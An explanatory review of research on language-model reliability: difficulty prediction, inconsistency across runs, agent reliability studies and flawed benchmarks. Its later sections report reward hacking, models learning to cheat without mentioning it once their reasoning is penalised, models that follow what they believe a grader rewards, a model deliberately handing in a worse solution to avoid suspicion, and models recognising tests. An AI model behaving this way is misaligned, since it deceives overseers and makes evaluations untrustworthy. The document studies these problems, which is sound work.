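*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, a 2024 paper in Nature, found that human intuition about difficulty was not a good guide to where the models of the time would fail. Larger models got more answers right overall but did not become reliable on tasks that people find easy, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could stop checking the answers. Those models are now several generations old, and their error rates do not describe current ones. Later work has given a more promising answer to the question the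 paper raised, which is whether anything about a task predicts failure better than human intuition does.

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate the demands of each question on 18 scales. These cover abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, fields of knowledge such as natural science, and other sources of difficulty such as how unusual or long the task is. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might score 4 for modelling minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating records how hard it is to get the answer by guessing, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice question with four options has a one in four chance of being right.

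The team had GPT-4o apply these scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five human raters. The team then ran 15 language models on all the questions and gave each model an ability score on every scale, which is the level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 in natural science.

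An ability defined this way, unlike a benchmark score, should stay the same when the mix of questions changes. The Llama model answered 62 per cent of the natural-science questions correctly. If somebody added hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, its score would fall below 40 per cent, but its success rate at each level of demand would not change, so its ability would still be 4.3. The ratings also help explain why a model fails. A model with an ability of 2 in logical reasoning will probably fail a question that demands 4, however much chemistry it knows.

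To predict individual answers, the researchers trained a small program for each language model. The program takes a question's 19 ratings and returns the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared it with a program that used numerical summaries of the question's words, and with a language model they had trained to predict success from the questions' full text.

They measured the program's accuracy with a statistic called AUROC. This is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a random question the model answered correctly than to a random question it got wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

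| Questions to predict | Program using the 19 ratings | Language model trained on the questions | Program using word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings do no better than the trained language model, though they take far less computation to use once GPT-4o has produced them. Their advantage grows as the questions become less familiar, which suggests that they capture something general about difficulty and not just quirks of particular tests. On unfamiliar benchmarks, the program using word summaries does slightly worse than chance.

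With an AUROC of 0.75, the program still misorders one in four pairs of a success and a failure. That may be good enough to decide which of two models should handle a request, or to send the riskiest tenth of requests to a person, but not to tell a doctor that a particular answer about a drug is safe. Here too, the program predicted success rates for groups of questions better than individual failures. On unfamiliar benchmarks, its predicted chances of success differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average.

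Predictions also got worse on unfamiliar benchmarks for some of the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, which answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute the declines to gaps in the range of demands their questions covered and to having too few questions that the best models get wrong. They propose extending the scales and adding harder questions, which developers will need to do repeatedly as models improve. All the questions were text, and few tested the back-and-forth work that agents do.

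A deeper limit comes from rating questions by abilities that make sense to people. Two questions with the same 19 ratings always get the same prediction, even if the model fails one of them for a reason unrelated to human difficulty. Counting the Ds in DEEPSEEK would presumably score low on every ability, yet DeepSeek-V3, which receives the word in chunks, kept getting it wrong. To distinguish that question from an equally easy one that the model can answer, a predictor would need another signal, such as the model's own estimate of whether it will succeed.

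## Why models answer the same question differently, and whether this is improving

When a model gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, nobody could predict whether its next answer will be right, even with a perfect rating of the question's difficulty. Average scores hide this variation. Suppose two models each complete 90 per cent of their tasks. One always fails the same tenth and always succeeds on the rest, while the other has an independent 90 per cent chance of success on every attempt at every task. Two measures distinguish these models. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed.

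| | Steady model | Erratic model |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@4 | 0.90 | 1 − 0.1⁴ = 0.9999 |
| pass^4 | 0.90 | 0.9⁴ = 0.66 |

Someone who can check the result and try again is better off with the erratic model, which almost never fails the same task four times in a row. A company that lets the model work unattended would probably prefer the steady one, because running it once on every task shows which tenth not to give it. The case for better benchmarks is strongest for steady failures, since testers can list them and developers can fix them. When failures are erratic, testers can measure how often they happen but can't give developers a list of tasks the model reliably fails.

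### Four sources of variation

Much of the variation comes from deliberate random sampling, which developers can switch off by setting the temperature to zero. Replies then become more repeatable but not necessarily right, because the model will keep giving a wrong answer if that answer is the most likely one. Switching off the randomness also disables any check that relies on it, such as asking a question twice and rejecting answers that disagree. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a model's accuracy may be highest at some other temperature, and that users cannot set the temperature of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

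A second source of variation is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant figures rounds 1,000 + 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model needs billions of operations for each token, and their order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks. Engineers can write software that always adds in the same order, though it usually runs slower, and commercial services seldom give customers that option.

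Users also phrase the same request in different ways. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports how much this matters on six benchmarks. The researchers gave each benchmark to 18 to 21 models in several wordings, and the table shows the median across models.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Right in every wording | Right in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |
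| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| BFCL (giving commands to other software) | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |

A typical model therefore solves about 94 per cent of the school problems on average, but only 78 per cent in every wording tested. For the most sensitive model, the gap on that benchmark was 71 points. The gap partly depends on how many wordings the researchers tried, because each extra one can lower but never raise the share that a model gets right every time. The SimpleQA scores suggest that most of these models were much weaker than the leading ones.

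On about 11 per cent of MMLU questions, the result for the original wording differed from the result for most wordings. The differences went in both directions, so the original wording did not systematically raise or lower scores. An average over hundreds of questions can therefore be sound even though the result on any one question is weak evidence of whether the model can answer it. Developers cannot remove this variation without controlling what users type. They could replace free text with menus and fixed templates, but that would remove much of the reason for using a language model.

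The last source is drift over long tasks. An agent that needs 100 actions to finish a job, gets each one right 99 per cent of the time and never recovers from a mistake will finish only 37 per cent of its jobs correctly. Small differences can also build up without any single clear mistake, since each action changes the situation the agent faces next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues explain in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) that random variation usually accumulates this way unless something corrects it. Developers can divide a job into short stages and check each one, though this takes time and reduces the agent's independence. Checks have to come before any irreversible action, such as sending an email.

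### Splitting error into a systematic and a random part

Hägele, Gema and their colleagues, most of them connected with Anthropic, wanted to know whether more capable models would fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average of a model's attempts is from the right result. Variance measures how widely the attempts scatter around that average. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". At 0, the model makes the same mistake every time, and at 1, all of its error comes from inconsistency.

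The calculation is simplest for their programming tasks, where automatic tests check the model's code and the error is the average squared distance from passing them all. If a task has one test and the model passes it with probability p, the error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). For the erratic model, p is 0.9, so the error of 0.10 consists of 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, and its error-incoherence is 90 per cent. The steady model has the same average error, but all of it comes from bias, so its error-incoherence is zero. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues used a related formula based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options, and two alternative formulas led to similar conclusions.

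The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about how an AI system should behave in safety-related situations. They usually collected at least 30 replies per question. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Sonnet 4 gave a different response on nearly every attempt.

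Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty could have explained the result. To rule this out, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those with more reasoning than that question's median and those with less. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had a much higher error-incoherence, meaning that their mistakes were less alike.

By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer raised accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suggest that a larger allowance gives a model more opportunity to correct its mistakes. An unusually long attempt within a fixed allowance may instead be a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. If so, the first finding is not a reason to cut every model's reasoning short.

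As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy MMLU questions became more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the researchers call that trend noisy. Error-incoherence is the random part's share of the total error, so it can rise while both parts fall, and a rise does not show that larger models are less dependable. Suppose a larger model cuts the systematic part from 5 points to 0.5 and the random part from 5 to 2.5. Its total error falls from 10 points to 3, but its error-incoherence rises from 50 to 83 per cent. Something like this happened on the hardest questions, where the larger models made fewer errors overall but reduced the systematic part faster than the random part.

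The same pattern appeared in a more artificial experiment. The researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface step by step. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but again bias fell much faster than variance. The networks appear to have learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to follow the steps toward it consistently.

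Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures on complex tasks may look more like industrial accidents than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, Arvan's worry about a model with a hidden plan would be less pressing, but the evidence is limited. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe their training objectives matched what people wanted. They expect systematic error to dominate when a developer rewards the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. The models they tested are also more than a year old.

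The split between random error and bias matters more than the forecast in the dispute over whether failures are fixable. As the intrinsic view emphasises, nobody can predict individual random errors, but repetition reduces them more easily than it reduces bias. When the researchers averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and the bias did not change.

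### How consistent AI agents have become

Rabanser, Kapoor and their colleagues at Princeton measured the consistency of 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months. The models ranged from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which came out by mid-2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent deals with simulated airline customers, and the team used the 26 tasks left after other researchers found errors in 24 of the original 50.

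The team borrowed four criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- **Consistency** covers whether repeated runs succeed equally often, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of computing.
- **Robustness** is the agent's accuracy under altered conditions divided by its ordinary accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The team reworded each task five times, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent.
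- **Predictability** compares the confidence an agent reports after a task with whether it succeeded.
- **Safety** depends on how often the agent breaks a rule and how serious the breach is.

To measure the consistency of outcomes, Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and calculated

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded. They then averaged this over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if four runs in five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. With enough runs, the steady model would score 1 and the erratic one 0.64. Five runs are too few for an exact estimate and tend to make agents look more consistent than they are. The erratic model would average 0.71, and an agent that succeeded on half its attempts at random would average 0.2 instead of 0.

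Outcome consistency was low throughout, and even the newest models did not reliably improve on both benchmarks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. They tended to choose similar kinds of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. The computing resources they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly over the 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely changed on GAIA. The researchers leave safety out of the average because an average can hide a rare catastrophe. Under their safety formula, an agent that did the worst possible damage in one task out of 100 and behaved perfectly in the others would score 0.99.

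Recent models' confidence matched their success rates more closely, and they broke fewer rules, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Agents handled failed tools and changed data formats well but had more trouble with rewording. Models differed widely in how well they handled rewording, and the latest ones were modestly better. Agents did not become consistently better at telling which tasks they had solved and which they had failed, and on GAIA some of the newest models became worse at this.

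An agent's confidence can be well calibrated on average and still not help the user find its failures. An agent that succeeds on 80 per cent of tasks and reports 80 per cent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it succeeds or fails.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to approach a task, so it varies more between runs. Their formula may also account for some of the difference, because a small model that fails a hard task five times out of five gets the maximum consistency score of 1. If its successor succeeds three times out of five, the score on that task falls to 0.04, although most users would prefer the successor. Consistency scores can therefore stay flat even as new models begin to solve tasks that older ones always failed. Comparing only tasks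 that both models solve at least once would partly correct for this.

The study has other limits. The team set the temperature to zero to exclude deliberate sampling, but had to leave the reasoning models on their default settings, so the study does not cleanly separate the effects of sampling from those of rounding. The team also ran each benchmark with only one harness, and another might have produced different results.

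*Key Findings*, the Princeton team's regularly updated results page, interprets the uneven progress as evidence that developers improve what they target. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, which it attributes to deliberate effort, while consistency improved little, which suggests that developers had not yet targeted it. This application of the benchmark view to reliability is plausible, but neither the page nor the paper documents what the companies trained their models to do. Better calibration could also be a by-product of greater general ability.

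Reliability rose more on τ-bench than on GAIA, which offers a little support for this idea. τ-bench was released in 2024 together with pass^k, so developers who competed on it had a published measure of consistency from the start. However, Rabanser and colleagues suspect that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, and 26 tasks are too few to tell which explanation is right.

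### An exam of easy questions

In November 2026 Google researchers published a test of consistency, *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 short questions in text and pictures that most people would find easy. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

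Under the strictest measure, a model passes a family of four questions only if it answers all of them correctly on each of four attempts, 16 correct answers in all. The best five of 18 models got between 96 and 98 per cent of questions right on a single attempt, but passed an average of only 85.8 per cent of families. GPT-6.2 Astra led, passing 92.4 per cent of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 80.5 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 73.7 and the weakest model at 18.6.

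Few of these failures happened because a model could not do the task at all. Among the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues compare in detail, the lowest score was 98.5 per cent when one success in four attempts was enough. Across all 18 models, this looser score was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the strict one.

A model passes a family only if all 16 of its answers are correct, which makes small error rates look large. Faisal reports that Astra got 97.8 per cent of single answers right. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed only 0.978¹⁶, or 70 per cent, of the families. If it had got every answer wrong in a few families and every answer right in the rest, it would have passed 97.8 per cent. It passed 92.4 per cent, which is much closer to the second figure, so Astra resembles the steady model more than the erratic one. Most of its mistakes cluster in particular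 families, where testers can find them.

People make slips on such questions too. Faisal reports that the human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, even though the researchers kept an original question only if at least three of four raters got it right. If slips fell at random, a person with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right about 21 per cent of the time. The true figure would be higher, because real slips probably cluster as well. Perfection is a demanding standard for anyone, but still a reasonable one for software that nobody supervises.

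About 73 per cent of the wrong answers involved misperceiving a picture. According to Faisal, mistakes about positions, directions or paths made up 31 per cent of all errors, and miscounted objects another 23 per cent. Extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols, probably because a model can recheck a calculation by reasoning, but if it has misread the picture, it may keep reasoning from the same false description. If so, developers would need to improve how the model processes images, because more reasoning time would not be enough.

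### Whether measurement caused the progress

Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that leading models made "significant progress" on the exam over the preceding six months. This is compatible with the Princeton results because the two cover different periods and tasks. Kelly and colleagues chose their questions in May and June 2026 using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models of about that generation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 are also among the newest models in the Princeton study, so Google's six months begin roughly when Princeton's 24 months end. The exam consists of single questions, while the Princeton team tested agents on longer jobs.

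The exam probably did not cause much of the progress. Google released it only on 24 November and kept 432 of the 544 questions private. The two models with the highest single-attempt scores came from OpenAI, which presumably had no access to the questions while training them. Google's researchers had the exam all along, yet Gemini 4 Carbon was well behind Astra.

Informal measurement, in the form of people posting models' mistakes online, may have helped models improve. Kelly and colleagues began by collecting widely shared social-media posts about elementary mistakes, which developers could also read. A company embarrassed by a miscounted picture has a reason to train its next model on counting. But better general reasoning and image processing would produce the same improvement without any such effort, and the published scores are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A more informative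 comparison would follow two equally difficult sets of tasks over several releases, with developers tracking consistency on only one of them.

Some of the progress may also come from how Google built the exam. A question qualified only if at least one of the five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, so the models had 20 chances to make an error on each question. If each model has a 1 per cent chance of getting a certain question wrong on any attempt, that question has an 18 per cent chance of qualifying. When it qualifies, at least one of the 20 answers must be wrong, so the error rate in those attempts averages about 5.5 per cent. If the same models answer it again, their expected error rate is 1 per cent, so they appear to have improved about fivefold without having changed.

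Rerunning the older models on the finished exam would remove this illusion, but newer models would still have a subtler advantage. The questions target weaknesses that existed in mid-2026, so a new model that has lost those weaknesses and acquired others will score higher even if it fails just as often in everyday use. The choice of models may also bias comparisons between companies. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, so fewer questions may target weaknesses that OpenAI's later models inherited.

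Google is running a public contest until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which should help the exam cover newer weaknesses. Adding those questions will lower scores by design, as the original selection did, so a drop after the update would not mean that the models had become less reliable. For the same reason, the exam's error rates don't measure how often models get ordinary questions wrong.

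On the same questions in the same month, one model passed 18.6 per cent of families and another 92.4 per cent, a gap that does not depend on how anyone measures change over time. Inconsistency on easy questions is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and developers can reduce it a great deal, whatever its cause. Inconsistency remains high on longer tasks. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* relays a TechCrunch report on ShellBench, a November 2026 test in which agents handle emails, calendars, bills and similar chores. The top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, had three identical runs at each task and succeeded in all three on fewer than half of the tasks.

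ShellBench also exposed failures that look far from random. In one task, agents overlooked the need to collect a child from school in 79.5 per cent of cases. Running the agent again would seldom correct the mistake, but a developer who ran the test even a few times would almost certainly see it.

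## How benchmarks come to mislead

If a test shows that agents forget to collect a child from school, a developer can train the next model until its score on that task improves. The benchmark view depends on the new model also forgetting fewer children in real use, but it may not if the test contains mistakes, the model has already seen the answers, training has hidden the evidence of a fault without removing it, or the model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

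### Wrong answer keys

Many older benchmarks contain faulty questions. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 26 of 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and corrected the answer to another. One of the removed questions mentions ten cattle stalls in its first sentence and twenty in its second. Faulty questions made up 9 per cent of the sample, although the paper's introduction puts the figure for GSM8K at 5 per cent. The researchers also removed 352 of 600 questions from VQA v2.0, a set of questions about photographs.

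On most of the fifteen benchmarks, faulty questions accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. Developers who blamed the remaining errors on the tests were partly right, but the faulty questions also hid real mistakes. No model got everything right on most of the cleaned benchmarks. Given a sentence in which somebody stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, most of the models took "it" to mean the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first more than 85 per cent of the time. Developers can fix errors this regular, but only after noticing them among the faulty questions.

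Errors in a benchmark's answer key do the most damage when scores are high. If 5 per cent of the official answers are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score 95 per cent. A model that scores 98 per cent must be giving some of the same wrong answers as the key, perhaps because they were in its training data.

Corrections can also reorder a ranking. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second in one comparison after researchers revised the benchmark. Another benchmark marked "5 dollars" wrong because its answer key listed "$5". The Stanford researchers look for questions that unusually many models get wrong, have a language model explain the possible flaws, and send the suspect questions to human reviewers. Across nine benchmarks, 84 per cent of the questions they flagged had real flaws. That figure does not show how many flawed questions they missed.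 Both teams look for questions where models disagree with the answer key, so they will tend to miss errors in the key that the models also make.

The remedy is to maintain the benchmarks. Vendrow and colleagues produced corrected "platinum" versions of the fifteen benchmarks, on which a perfect score is possible, and want the field to keep using such tests until models reach that score. The Stanford team wants benchmark owners to keep correcting errors after publication, but has found many reluctant to commit to the work.

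### Settings that move the score

Even with a flawless set of questions, the same model can get different scores depending on how the test is run. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* summarises an analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which varied how it ran two well-known tests, GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions) and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software).

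| What changed | Test | Effect on the same model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the prompt and temperature | GPQA-Diamond | between 74% and 80% |
| Harness around the model | SWE-bench Verified | up to 11 points for GPT-5, up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking |
| Company hosting the model | GPQA-Diamond | GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others |

The differences between hosts came from faults such as cut-off replies, length limits and settings that never reached the model. These faults affected new models most, so scores are least dependable just after a release, when the most people are looking at them.

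A benchmark score depends on the harness and host as well as the model. If a host cuts replies short, its customers get worse answers, and a test on that host correctly measures the service they receive. The score misleads readers who treat it as a property of the model alone. For example, a five-point lead in a developer's announcement may come entirely from a better harness. Developers can publish their settings, and a company choosing a model can test it with the harness and host it intends to use.

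### Leaked questions and Goodhart's law

Published benchmark questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, a problem called contamination. Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7, or 76 per cent, and beat a model that can solve 75 per cent of new questions but has memorised no answers.

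Answers can also leak during the test. The Decoder reports that IQuest-Coder, a fairly small programming model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. A developer then discovered that the test environment contained the full history of each software project, including changes made after the bug appeared. The model had been looking up the fixes there.

A test can mislead without any leak, because developers train towards it. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. People usually state Goodhart's law more broadly: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A score is useful because it normally correlates with the ability people care about, but training rewards anything that raises the score, including methods unrelated to that ability.

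One result of this is reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward for a task without doing the task as intended. The security company Gray Swan has a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat in this way across 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists Grok 4.7 at 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 62.8 per cent. Gray Swan attributes reward hacking largely to training in which a model earns its reward by passing a check.

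A spread that wide suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce reward hacking. It also means that a passed check is much weaker evidence for some models than for others. Even the low rates are not negligible, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, as Gray Swan points out. A model that cheats on 4.1 per cent of 50 daily opportunities will cheat about twice a day.

Evidence of "benchmaxxing", the industry's term for tuning a model to the tests, is usually weaker when it concerns a particular model. iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky* relays a Bloomberg report that some Google employees doubted whether Gemini 4 Argon was as good as its scores, especially at programming. They may be right, but their doubts are impressions from inside one company, not measurements.

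Benchmark designers usually keep questions private to guard against leaks and write new ones to guard against memorisation. Google's exam of easy questions uses both methods. But outsiders cannot correct an answer key they cannot see, so keeping questions private makes faulty ones harder to fix. Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the questions. The Decoder notes that OpenAI secretly funded the development of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's own mathematics benchmark.

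### Penalising the mention of a shortcut

Developers monitor models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. If they also penalise those signs during training, a model can learn to cheat without mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task passes its checks 30 per cent of the time, a shortcut always passes, and each pass earns one point. If a grader deducts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut, an honest attempt earns 0.3 points on average, a shortcut the model mentions earns 0.5, and one it doesn't mention earns 1. Training makes the highest-scoring behaviour more common, which in this case is taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

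Google accidentally created an incentive of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any production model, by applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of it in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start to 36.4 per cent by the end.

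If shortcuts increased in proportion to the signs of them in the solutions, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 by the end. Silent shortcuts rose about fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while open ones fell only from 888 to about 800. Anyone counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more often.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. Two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a leading model, but the effect was in the direction expected from the incentive.

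A penalty can have a similar effect without targeting talk of cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which researchers applied a standard penalty to openly available models for drifting too far from their original versions. The models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. One plausible explanation is that the original models rarely wrote about cheating, so the penalty discouraged such text.

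In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi quotes Google as saying that it avoids using its monitors' output as a training signal. Instead, it uses what they find to close loopholes in the training tasks. This removes the shortcut, so a model has nothing to gain by hiding it. But engineers have to find each loophole, and monitoring may still get harder for other reasons, including indirect pressure on the reasoning from other parts of training.

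Siegel and Turpin's *Beyond the Black Box* describes a different approach, in which models are trained to admit to shortcuts. In the experiments, a prompt might say that a Stanford professor believes the answer is A, and the grader would reward A even when it was wrong. Ordinary models learned to choose A and invent reasons for it. Models first trained to acknowledge the influence of such hints also learned to choose A, but almost always said that the hint had influenced them. The method makes the fault visible without removing it, so somebody still has to read the admission and act on it.

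### Learning to please the grader

Training can also teach a model to work out what its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intent, so both get the same scores. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell them apart.

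Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved early and late in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They trained one version of each copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another version on documents in which the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. They then gave each version a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

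| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The right-hand pair of results shows how a better score can mislead. If testers grade for honesty and the models believe it, the late copy breaks its promise less than half as often as the early one, so it looks safer. But if the models believe the grader wants the task finished, the late copy breaks its promise more than twice as often as the early one. The GPT-4o update had shown that rewarding approval can produce flattery, but here the behaviour depends on what the model believes about the reward.

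These copies of o3 were not the released product, and the trend towards the grader was stronger on some tasks than on others. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early copy much more honest, probably by drawing attention to promises in general. But Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in another model, gpt-oss-120b. In versions that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

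More training examples of the usual kind may not help, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets full marks on those too. Testers can use pairs of beliefs, as this experiment did, but only if they are allowed to retrain the model. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because a capable model may recognise that as a test. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and wrote its code in the style the user preferred.

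### When a model recognises the test

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or examining its internal activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* takes the last approach with Llama-3.3-70B. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from prompts in real use, which suggests that a model can represent the difference without writing about it.

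How often models recognise that they are being tested depends heavily on the method. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the rate rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent between early and late copies from one reinforcement-learning run. Some training meant to improve alignment at least doubled the rate. Asking a model directly whether it is being tested can produce far higher figures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 labelled traditional tests, such as SWE-bench, as tests almost 100 per cent of the time, but gave that label to only 5.4 per cent of real conversations. The model may have relied on crude clues, since programming exercises differ from ordinary chats in many ways, but such clues are enough to distinguish these tests from real use.

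Recognising a test does harm only if it changes what the model does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, write that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, in which a model gained access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment that trained models on purpose to behave safely when a prompt looked like a test and unsafely when it looked like real use. The experiment shows that training can create this difference in behaviour, but not how often it does so by accident.

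According to the newsletter review that quotes Google's monitoring policy, Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of tests than earlier Gemini models, but the evidence is mixed on whether this affected the results.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys three remedies: making tests resemble real use, keeping information about tests out of the training data, and suppressing the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tries the third. The researchers trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its Python code only during tests. They then altered its internal activity while it ran, and it behaved as though it were in real use. Because they had planted the habit themselves, they could check that the method worked. A developer looking for an unknown habit cannot check this way,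 and the altered model is not quite the same as the one customers will get.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI builds realistic tests from recent conversations with an existing model, using only those from users who allow this and removing identifying details. It then deletes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. Automatic graders search the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit looks for kinds not seen before. OpenAI uses the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release.

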